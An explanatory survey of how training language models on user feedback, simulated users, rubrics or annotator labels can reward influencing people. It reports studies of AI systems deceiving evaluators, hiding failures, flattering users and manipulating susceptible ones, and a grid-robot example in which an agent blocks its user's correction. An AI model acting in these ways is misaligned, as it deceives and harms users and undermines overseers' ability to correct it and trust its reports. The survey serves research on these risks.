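But hearts reflect an unrepresentative sample of users' states. Users gave one to only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly, and the hearts clustered in areas such as personal writing and bonding with the AI. Han and colleagues raised the share of positive examples to 10% for training. The reward model therefore learns a great deal from users who are pleased enough to react, and treats a message without a heart as lacking approval, whether the user was annoyed, satisfied or busy.

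Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies that received hearts was also associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation was one reason for choosing hearts as the signal, but it doesn't lengthen the horizon, because each label still records a reaction to one reply. Next-day return, which Han and colleagues list as another possible signal, would lengthen it.

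Training for the final policy combined the heart model with models of helpfulness and safety, both based on expert annotators' comparisons. Each model had its own set of prompts, so users' reactions shaped the policy on some prompts and annotators' judgements shaped it on others.

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace explicit ratings with a judge model that scores each of the assistant's replies +1, −1 or 0 based on the user's next message. For instance, a repeated question suggests dissatisfaction, while "that worked" suggests approval. If the message contains a correction, the judge model also turns it into a hint for further training. Training continues while people use the assistant.

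Training credits each reply with the reaction that follows it, so the personal assistant is closer to myopic than to real-time reward. It would move towards real-time reward if training summed the reactions over a conversation. The continual updates also weaken the freezing claim, since a complaint from Alice in March can influence the policy that same month, although the way the judge model interprets her messages stays fixed.

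The experiments didn't test what happens when users change their minds. Language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a constant preference. The student, for example, always disliked formatting that looked AI-written. When all three shared one AI assistant, it adapted to a user's preference after about ten sessions on average. That is fast enough to follow many real changes in preference, but an assistant that adapts this quickly could also help cause them.

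Some systems combine judgements from different moments. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains a shopping assistant on the shopper's next message and final purchase, so it learns from their preferences both during the session and at the end. If the assistant has talked the shopper into a more expensive brand, the purchase counts in favour of recommending it, whatever the shopper said they wanted at the start.

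### Training with simulated users

Simulated users make it easier to train models over many turns, but their role in the reward varies. In *CollabLLM*, a language model plays a user with an underlying goal, such as producing a particular article. The reward for a response depends on how the conversation continues over the next few turns. It combines closeness to a reference solution, a penalty for length, and an AI judge's score for qualities such as interactivity.

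The simulated user may reveal the goal gradually, but the goal and the reference solution don't change. This resembles initial reward if the goal counts as what the user wanted at the start. In practice it is closer to privileged reward, because the standard comes from an existing document and the user never judges the result. Even though the reward didn't include any real person's satisfaction, Wu and colleagues found that satisfaction was 17.6% higher with their model in a study with 201 participants.

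*MIMESIS* separates the user from the judge more sharply. Phan and colleagues trained a user simulator to behave in 13 realistic ways, including gradually changing what it asks for. They then froze the simulator and trained the agent, mainly rewarding it for success at the task. The simulated user can revise its requirements, but the task's fixed rule determines whether the agent succeeded. An additional method does use the simulated user's private thoughts, which a "coach" converts into advice about what the user needed.

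*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) uses a simulated user's feelings as the reward. The simulator updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after every reply. A dialogue lasts at most ten turns, and its reward is the last score divided by 100. The user's state at the end determines the reward for the whole dialogue, so this is closest to final reward.

*RLVER* doesn't match final reward exactly, because it measures how the person feels at the end, whereas final reward scores each step by how the person at the end would judge it. A user could finish with an emotion score of 90 and still think the third reply was dishonest. That opinion would lower the total under final reward, but in *RLVER* it matters only if it affects the user's mood. Emotions are part of θ, so the purpose of this training is to change the person's cognitive state.

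Rewarding only the last score also ignores how the user was doing earlier in the dialogue. A dialogue in which the user stays at 30 for nine turns and reaches 90 on the tenth gets a higher reward than one in which the user is at 80 throughout (0.9 against 0.8). Real-time reward would add up the scores from every turn and favour the second dialogue, by 800 to 360. Wang and colleagues also mention using each turn's score for intermediate steps, which would be closer to real-time reward, but they describe the last score as the reward in their experiments.

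At every turn in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026), a simulated user estimates the probability of ending the conversation, and training uses that estimate as an immediate reward. If training sums these rewards over the conversation, the method approximates real-time reward, with willingness to continue as a proxy for approval.

### Grading by AI models and rubrics

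A reward based on rubrics doesn't need to depend on any user's state. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, based on a reference answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard formula. A model answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is

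(weights of desired criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / total weight

A rubric for a medical question might give weight 5 to advising a visit to a doctor, weight 3 to naming the likely cause and weight 2 to avoiding a specific dose. A response that advises the visit and avoids the dose but doesn't name a cause scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7, regardless of how the user later reacts.

This is Case 3, a fixed standard that doesn't depend on the interaction, so the reward is privileged. The standard depends on the reference answer, the model that wrote the criteria and the model that applies them. It can only very loosely be called a person's cognitive state, although people's judgements shaped all three.

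Using several AI judges produces another mixture. *Judging the Judges* (2026) puts an ensemble of judges into the training loop and uses their disagreement as part of the training signal. A standard reward model doesn't use disagreement between annotators in a comparable way. But disagreement between models about a criterion doesn't show how a user's own judgement would change over time.

Placed in the same terms as before, the main recent set-ups look like this:

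| Set-up | Step | Judge and time of judgement | Horizon | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, Han and colleagues | One reply | The user, after reading the reply | One reply | Myopic reward |
| OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues | One reply | A model that reads the user's next message | One reply | Myopic reward |
| RLVER, Wang and colleagues | One turn | A simulated user's mood at the end | Up to ten turns | Final reward, approximately |
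| CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues | One turn | A goal set beforehand and an AI judge | The next few turns | Initial or privileged reward |
| MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues | One turn | A fixed test of task success | Whole conversation | Privileged reward |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | One response | Criteria written before training | One response | Privileged reward |

The work in this group that uses longer horizons also uses simulated users. If one model plays every user, the second assumption in Claim 2, shared dynamics, holds in training almost by construction, because every simulated user reacts by the same rule. The policy learns to act on that rule. Training does not test whether real people change in the same way, and by the time they use the system, the policy may already be influencing them.

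## Influence that training rewards in theory

An objective that depends on a person's judgement can reward the policy for changing that judgement or for keeping it from changing. People also change when no AI system is involved, so any claim about influence needs a baseline.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy as the baseline. The probabilities of each possible sequence of cognitive states under this policy describe how the person would have changed without the system. A policy influences the person if it produces different probabilities. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. If even one optimal policy leaves the person's natural development alone, the objective has no influence incentive, although training might still find an optimal policy that influences them.

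Suppose Alice, without an assistant, has a 30% chance of giving up her diet by March. An assistant that raises the chance to 60% influences her, and so does one that lowers it to 5%. Keeping someone's preferences the same therefore counts as influence if those preferences might otherwise have changed. The definition covers good influence as well as bad, so a maths tutor who teaches a pupil to enjoy algebra also influences the pupil.

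The baseline of inaction is hard to specify for a chatbot. Doing nothing could mean sending no reply, refusing every request or never having existed, in which case the user might have asked a friend. In a news feed example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by votes would show it by default. They admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The definition also covers side effects. A system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible gains nothing from changing people, but its random actions may still change them, and Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive. Earlier researchers used a narrower definition, under which the system must be able to gain by controlling the person's cognitive state. They assumed that accidental changes are usually less harmful than changes a system has a direct reason to cause. Carroll and colleagues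 prefer the broader definition because this assumption seems to fail in many real settings, and they cite a simulated recommender system as an example.

### Annotators, users and simulated people

Training could favour influence on three different people:

| Person | When the policy's outputs reach them | How changing them could raise the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | While they judge responses | Their changed judgement becomes a label |
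| Deployed user | When they use the system | Their reactions enter further training |
| Person in a simulated conversation | At every turn of training | Their later messages or ratings affect the score |

If developers never train on users' reactions after deployment, nothing that happens to those users can raise the reward. The policy may still influence them through behavior it learned from annotators or simulated people. A chatbot that learns to calm simulated patients because they give higher ratings when calm will probably try to calm real patients too.

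In the standard pipeline, annotators don't read the policy's responses while it trains against a finished reward model, so the policy can't change their minds at that stage. But the labels may already reflect influence from earlier responses. Suppose an annotator compares a cautious medical answer with a confident one. With their initial level of trust, they would score the cautious answer 1 and the confident one 0. But reading the confident answer makes them more trusting, so they give it 2 and still give the cautious answer 1.

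The label records the annotator's judgement after reading. With these scores, the reward model learns that the confident answer wins 73% of comparisons, whereas it would have won 27% under the annotator's starting judgement. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty weight β is 0.5, the trained policy gives the confident answer 88% of the time. This can happen even if the policy has no model of the annotator, because the score already includes the answer's effect on them. Freezing the reward model prevents further influence on its labels but preserves the reward for influence that has already happened.

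### What a fixed reward function removes

If the reward function is fixed, changing the person's judgement can't alter the score, so many people would expect an agent to have no reason to change the person. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when this reasoning works. It studies agents that might tamper with the process that produces their reward by altering the program that computes the reward, corrupting the feedback that trains that program, or distorting the information they receive about the world.

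Their running example is a robot on a grid that gains a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock. Suppose the grid contains one diamond and three rocks, and the robot can rewrite its reward function so that rocks gain points instead. A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it rewrites the function, brings in the rocks and receives 3 points instead of 1. An agent that evaluates every future by its current reward function has no reason to do this, because three rocks are worth −3 under that function.

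However, judging by the current function can give an agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose the user plans to switch the robot's goal to rocks. A robot that anticipates its own later behaviour expects −3 with the switch and 1 without it, so it gains by blocking the user. Everitt and colleagues also count preventing an update as tampering. A robot that ignores the switch's effect on its later behaviour plans as if it will keep collecting diamonds, so it expects no benefit from blocking the user. Carroll and colleagues identify this second kind of agent with a version of initial reward in which the agent replans at every step, each time using the person's current judgement for the whole plan.

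If the assistant is always scored by Alice's January reward function, her contentment in March doesn't affect the score. The assistant therefore gains nothing directly by making her easier to please, such as by soothing her until she stops caring about her diet. Carroll and colleagues agree that using the initial reward removes this direct incentive.

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. A system can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the system's actions to a reward. Under real-time reward, one path runs from the assistant's reply to Alice's cognitive state and then to her rating. Fixing the judge removes this path. Another may remain, because her cognitive state also affects what she types, buys and eats, and the fixed reward function may score those things. The diagram shows only that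 the assistant might have a reason to use this remaining path.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong et al., 2020) focuses on systems that are still learning their reward function. It calls a learning process uninfluenceable if what the system learns depends only on background facts about the environment, which the system's actions can't alter. Learning from labels that a developer finished collecting before training began meets this condition with respect to the new policy. A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the system's actions can't change the reward function it learns on average.

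Unriggable learning can still go wrong. Suppose an assistant thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer refusals or completed orders, and can confuse her into reporting the opposite of what she wants. Whether or not it confuses her, it expects each answer half the time, so the average doesn't shift. But if it does confuse her, it always learns the wrong preference.

When the system can rig the process, it may even choose something worse by every standard it is considering. The following numbers illustrate the problem:

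| Assistant's action | Score if Alice wants refusals | Score if Alice wants orders | What the assistant learns | Score it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Alice alone | 5 | 3 | She wants orders | 3 |
| Pressure Alice | 4 | 2 | She wants refusals | 4 |

Pressure lowers the score by one point whichever preference is right, but it moves the learning process to the preference that gives a higher score. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process which people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. Freezing the labels avoids this but excludes genuine changes of mind. It also requires developers to settle a great deal in advance. If the rule is to ask a parent, for example, they have to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

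### What remains under initial reward

Carroll and colleagues give an example, which they admit is slightly implausible, of how a policy can gain by changing what a person wants even though the reward function is fixed. A man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. Because his target determines how much he drinks, an AI system can get him to drink two units by making him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three. This is ideal by his initial standard, and the score rises from −1 to 0, but the same situation scores −5 by his new standard because he misses his target and worries about it.

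The policy may also gain reward by preventing a change in the person's preferences. In the cooking game from the formal model, suppose a player who cares only about plates and the overall score wanders near some onions. Delivering one would be easy and would help the team, but it would also make the player like onions more and spend less time on plates. That lowers the total reward as judged by the player's initial preferences, so a robot that maximises initial reward blocks the delivery.

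This is an instance of reward lock-in, in which a system keeps a person's reward function from changing when it otherwise would have. Carroll and colleagues adapted the term from "value lock-in", the idea that advanced AI might make the values of whole societies permanent. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his reward function, the optimal policy under initial reward keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he returns to his natural outlook, the policy changes him back, even though he now objects.

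The version of initial reward that replans at every step would leave Bob alone in that case, because it would use his new judgement. But as long as he remained a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one. A policy trained over long conversations against a frozen reward model lacks this partial protection, because the model's scores still reflect the judgement it learned at the start.

A policy that optimizes a person's initial reward can also change the preferences behind that reward. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants to become a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and gives it a reward of −10 at every step. The optimal policy under initial reward makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, because his original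 self wanted that. The optimal policy under real-time reward would leave him alone.

Derek's later score could be −10 or −1,000 without changing the policy, because the initial-reward objective doesn't include it. Optimizing initial reward can therefore produce arbitrarily bad results as measured by real-time reward. If the assistant plans again at every step, it encourages Derek while he is ambitious but stops once he is an unhappy poet.

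Whether the assistant wrongs Derek is debatable. People often pursue ambitions that they expect to be painful, and he accepted that poetry might not make him happy. But the example does show that a fixed reward function can reward a policy for acting in ways that change people. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with any single fixed judgement, not only the initial one. It therefore also affects privileged reward.

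### Why real-time reward favours influence

Real-time reward directly incentivizes the policy to move people into cognitive states in which they give high scores. Reinforcement learning can exploit regularities in how people change, as it can other regularities in the environment. Influencing someone may lower the score at first, but later gains can make up for the loss if the interaction is long enough.

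Carroll and colleagues prove this for a class of simple DR-MDPs. There are finitely many situations, two cognitive states and no chance events. The person starts in the uninfluenced state, changes only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and never changes back. The condition for the theorem is

(long-run average score after influence) − (best long-run average score without influence) > ε

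where ε is a positive number and at least one policy achieves the first average. Theorem 1 states that real-time reward then has an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Construct a policy that takes the quickest route to the point where influence is possible, influences the person and then follows the high-scoring behaviour.
2. With finitely many situations and no chance events, every fixed policy ends up repeating a cycle and so has a long-run average. The steps before the influence are limited in number, so they make less and less difference to the average as the horizon grows.
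3. For a long enough horizon H, the constructed policy therefore beats any given policy that avoids influence by more than ε × H in total.
4. There are finitely many such policies, so one horizon is long enough to beat them all, and every optimal policy must influence the person.

The last step covers only policies whose choices don't depend on the time left. A policy that uses the time left can gain only a limited amount more, and a longer horizon also outweighs that gain.

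Influence can raise the total reward even when the gain per step is small. Suppose a person scores every step at 5 if the system leaves them alone. If the system influences them, they score that step at −200 and each later step at 6. Influence then gives the higher total from 207 steps onwards, or after about seven months of daily exchanges. A stronger objection, with a score below −200, would only delay this point.

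The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and giving later rewards less weight (discounting) can cancel the effect. In the example, influence yields more total reward only if each step's reward is weighted at more than about 99.5% of the previous step's. The theorem also applies to welcome changes, such as teaching someone to read.

The theorem does not cover the case in which the person prefers inaction in both cognitive states, because that person can change back. But the best policy still exploits the same kind of difference in average scores, and its advantage grows with the horizon. Constant inaction scores a total of 5H over H steps. For any horizon of at least two steps, the best policy influences the person until the last step and scores 20H − 15. Over 100 steps, the best policy scores 1,985 and constant inaction scores 500, although the person would object to the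 influence every time.

### How the horizon changes the incentive

Long horizons can reward influence, but researchers have disagreed about whether shortening them solves the problem. Some recommend keeping systems myopic, while others have found influence incentives with a horizon of one step, or argued that a longer horizon can remove certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

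**Capability.** A kind of influence that takes ten turns can't occur in training conversations that last five. Longer conversations allow more kinds of influence, including all those possible in shorter ones.

Even when a system can influence a person, doing so may not increase its total reward if the interaction ends before it recovers the reward it gave up. The system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist in one step, but under real-time reward this earns more than inaction only if the interaction lasts at least three steps.

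**Hidden long-term losses.** Influence can also raise reward immediately but lower it by more later. Clickbait gets a click now but disillusions users about the quality of what they see. Suppose ordinary news scores 5 and clickbait scores 8 while the user trusts the feed, but everything scores 2 once the user has seen clickbait. With a one-step horizon, clickbait is the better choice. Over ten steps, showing clickbait first totals 26, while showing only ordinary news totals 50. This kind of delayed loss was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

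Even then, the optimal policy over ten steps shows clickbait at the last step, because the loss of trust would fall outside the horizon. The clickbait brings the total to 53. A policy that replans at every step with a horizon of at least two never acts at the last step of its plan, so it keeps to ordinary news.

The same kind of influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile as the horizon grows. In one of the appendix examples by Carroll and colleagues, inaction scores 1 at every step. Influence scores −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time:

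| Horizon (steps) | Total with influence | Total with inaction | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Inaction |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Inaction |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Inaction |

A developer who finds this influence at a horizon of ten could remove it by moving to five or to twenty. But other kinds of influence have different thresholds. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose developer lengthens the horizon to eliminate clickbait, after which the system learns to make users addicted. They conclude that changing the horizon is not guaranteed to avoid every incentive for influence.

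Training a chatbot on single replies can't reward strategies that need several turns, but it can reward influence that works within one reply, such as flattery or a confident tone. Without planning, the chatbot can adapt its answer to what the prompt reveals about the user, simply because similar answers scored well.

### When retraining doesn't help

New labels may only reinforce a change the system caused. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, a reward model fitted to his new ratings rewards the policy that keeps him in that state, and the next round of labels will look the same. Retraining breaks the cycle only if something else changes Bob, or if the labels come from people or periods the system hasn't influenced.

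Repeated retraining can also lengthen the horizon without anyone deciding to, as it does for a recommender that picks single videos by their predicted watch time for the session. Suppose that each session has two videos and that viewers behave as follows:

| Viewer | Calm video | Gripping video |
|---|---|---|
| New viewer | Watches 6 minutes and stays the same | Watches 4 minutes and becomes a fan |
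| Fan | Watches 5 minutes | Watches 20 minutes |

At first the system almost always shows calm videos, with an occasional gripping one. From its records, it predicts 12 minutes of viewing for a session that opens with a calm video (6 + 6) and 9 for one that opens with a gripping video (4 + 5), so it keeps opening with calm ones. But the records also show how long fans watch a second gripping video, so the system starts showing gripping videos to fans. After the next round of retraining, it predicts 24 minutes for a session that opens with a gripping video (4 + 20), so it begins opening with those and turning new viewers into fans.

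The system always chose one video at a time, but two rounds of retraining led it to a two-step plan. Carroll and colleagues identify this cycle of choosing and retraining as policy iteration, a standard method for solving reinforcement learning problems, and suggest treating the longest period the measure covers as the system's effective horizon. They write that nobody has yet studied how much prediction errors, changing audiences and rules that add variety weaken the effect in practice.

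Krueger, Maharaj and Leike examine auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). This is a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes, such as a recommender changing which users it has or what they like. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive hidden when the system behaves as if it were absent, and warn that a change in the training procedure can reveal it. For example, if a developer trains several one-step systems and keeps the one with the best user retention after a month, that selection rewards effects that take a month to appear, even though none of the systems was trained to produce them.

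### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Influence can change what a person believes without changing what they want. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of what the AI system did. They assume an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and tends to choose the behaviour that seems better given that belief. They prove that under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce policies with at least one of two faults, which they call deceptive inflation and overjustification.

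In deceptive inflation, a policy makes its performance look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator values a working program at 10 and a failed one at 0. If a coding assistant's program fails and the evaluator sees the error message, they give it 0. If the assistant hides the message, the evaluator thinks the program is 80% likely to work and gives it 8. Training therefore favours hiding the message, even though the program fails in both cases.

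Overjustification means accepting a worse outcome to make a good impression. If the program works and the assistant says little, the evaluator again gives 8, although the result is worth 10. An elaborate demonstration makes the evaluator certain that the program works but wastes time worth 1, so they give 9. Training favours the demonstration, although the evaluator would have been better off without it.

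In both cases the evaluator still values working programs just as much, and would correct the score if they saw the full record. Alice, by contrast, may know all the facts and still have stopped caring about her diet.

Lang and colleagues also examine what a developer can infer about the evaluator's values when the developer knows and accounts for what the evaluator could see. Sometimes the feedback then determines those values completely, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. In other realistic cases, several sets of values fit the same feedback, and more feedback of that kind can't distinguish between them. The team reports experiments that support both the concerns and some possible ways to reduce them.

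### From an incentive to learned behaviour

An influence incentive is a property of an objective's optimal policies, and training may not find any of them. Everitt and colleagues note that incentives to tamper matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. They leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning.

The standard pipeline also makes rare behaviour hard to learn. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a manipulative response that scores one point above the alternatives. At β = 0.1, the exactly optimal policy gives that response only about 2% of the time, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. Training might not reach that optimum. If it samples one response to each of 31,000 prompts, the number InstructGPT used in its last stage, and the chance stays at one in a million, the response has about a 97%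 chance of never appearing, which would leave the policy no reward from which to learn it.

Influence is much easier for training to find when it can grow gradually, because no single response has to contain a complete strategy for changing someone's mind. A starting model produces some answers that are slightly warmer or more confident than others. If those score better, training makes them more common, and a little more warmth or confidence may then score better still.

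A model may also influence people even if its latest training objective doesn't reward it for doing so. The text it first learned from includes advertising, flattery and political persuasion, which it may imitate in conversation. Finding that a chatbot changes its users' views therefore doesn't show that RLHF caused the behaviour. Researchers can test whether it did by training copies of the same starting model on different rewards and comparing how they affect users.

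## Experiments and incidents in which models influenced their evaluators

Most experiments on influence compare a model before and after training, and measure how people or simulated people rate its answers. A higher rating doesn't show that the person changed. Suppose Alice rates a reply about fast food 9 out of 10, when she would normally rate such replies 6. The reply may have agreed with what she already thought, given her a false belief (for instance, that the burger contains little salt), or made her care less about her diet. Training rewards the reply equally in all three cases, but only in the last did it change what she wants, and in the first it may not have changed her at all. The conclusions a study can support therefore depend on whose feedback trained the model and what the researchers measured in that person besides the rating.

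### Agreement in the preference data

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found it in several AI assistants fine-tuned with human feedback, then examined whether the feedback might be a cause. It described each pair of responses in the helpfulness half of the HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features and used Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the annotator's choice. With the other features equal, annotators somewhat favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs and biases, but they also favoured truthful responses. When the user is wrong, these preferences conflict, and the response favoured by the data depends on which effect is larger.

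*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later narrowed this finding by regrading HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, with a grader that also considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate, and preferring agreement in those cases doesn't reward flattery. The data therefore favour agreement only in some cases, depending on the topic, the user's openness and the instructions to annotators.

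A model can become sycophantic without changing its annotators. Their preference for agreeable answers can be stable, and a reward model that learns this preference has learned their judgement correctly. Sycophancy is evidence that people reward agreement, but it shows influence only if the agreement then changes what someone believes or wants.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation turns a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. They consider prompts that imply a false belief and sort the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing. For the exact optimum of the RLHF objective with a KL penalty, they show that

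change in the probability of agreeing = p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M_all

Here M_agree is the average of e^(score/β) over the starting model's agreeing responses, M_correct is the same average over its correcting responses, and M_all is the average over all of them. Agreement rises exactly when M_agree is greater than M_correct.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, every agreeing response scores 1.5 and every correcting response scores 1. The trained policy then agrees 40% of the time at β = 0.5 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. The reward model's preference is the same in both cases, and only the strength of the optimisation differs. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, the trained policy never does either.

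The direction of the change depends only on the two groups' average scores when the penalty is strong, but a few very high scores can outweigh the average when it is weak. Suppose correcting responses always score 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and 10% score 3, perhaps because they are unusually warm, for an average of 0.3. If the starting model agrees half the time, light training at β = 2 lowers agreement to 45%, which a developer checking for sycophancy would see as an improvement, but heavier training at β = 0.5 raises it to 85%.

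Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores to comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose annotators choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because the false belief is dangerous. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned scores are slightly higher on average for correcting responses.

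Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then generated several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

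This is good evidence for the mechanism, and it also shows that the reward favoured correction on most prompts. But the measurement didn't involve people, and the model was told to agree or correct in each response, so the scores may not match those of its spontaneous answers. It is also unclear why annotators favour agreement when they do. They may like a supportive tone, or they may share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, because of the second reason, training on users' ratings of their own conversations makes models more sycophantic than training on independent annotators' ratings, but they don't test this.

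They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts β × log(M_agree / M_correct) from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief in the prompt. In the first example, the deduction is 0.5, which equals the advantage that agreement had, and it returns the policy to agreeing 20% of the time. The correction doesn't reduce the starting model's sycophancy, and it requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement. The team has not trained a model with it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar deduction reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers.

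### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

In the work on sycophancy, a reward model usually takes the place of the evaluator. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with about seven billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and write short programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the team could measure how often people approved a wrong one. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, as an approximation of human checking.

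The team then hired 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Training made the outputs more convincing but barely more correct:

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Wrong answers they approved before | After |
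|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The story questions had two possible answers, so evaluators with an error rate of 58.5% did worse than chance. They weren't simply careless, because most of them made more errors on the trained model's outputs despite spending at least as long on them. As a control, the team trained models to be correct rather than to win approval. Correctness improved, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less, which supports the team's explanation that the flawed reward was responsible.

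Here the evaluators' belief about a particular answer changed. Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct verdicts, so they wanted the same thing throughout and would presumably have reversed their verdicts on seeing the answer key. Lang and colleagues analysed this situation in theory, and it differs from Alice's change of mind.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the result reflects ordinary RLHF. They found in the code that the reward models scored answers about a story without access to the story, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. During training, the language model received only the beginning of each story, fewer than 500 tokens out of an average of about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer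 the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and supported it with an argument.

They then re-ran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story instead of a shortened one. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer language model, it learned little, but the pattern did not return. The truncation therefore explains why accuracy failed to improve, but the original pattern seems to depend also on the older model or other details.

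Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they re-ran only one of the three set-ups. They report milder truncation in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they did not retrain that model. The finding that these particular outputs misled people still stands, but their critique removes most of the support for the claim that a standard pipeline would produce such outputs, at least for the story questions. A developer would normally give the reward model the material needed to judge an answer, but can't always do so. When neither the model nor its judge can identify the right answer, training can improve little except how well the model argues for its answer.

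The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback, which they distinguish from systems trained on annotators' labels. Carroll, who advised on the critique, also co-led the main experiment on user feedback.

### Simulated users who rewarded harmful advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked what a chatbot would learn if developers trained it on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations and the simulated users rated them. The researchers then trained the chatbot on those ratings using Kahneman–Tversky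 optimisation, which needs only good or bad labels instead of comparisons.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit they wanted to continue | To encourage the habit | 1 |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success or steer the user away from booking | 2 |
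| Advice on a risky choice | The experience that followed a harmful choice | To leave out the drawbacks | 2 |
| Political questions | Agreement with their view | To agree, however extreme the view | 1 |

The starting model almost always behaved well in these settings, except in some of the advice conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

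In a further test, only some of the therapy users rated harmful support positively. Their backgrounds implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else appropriately. It could also tell the two groups apart by other differences in their backgrounds, without an explicit statement that a user was gullible.

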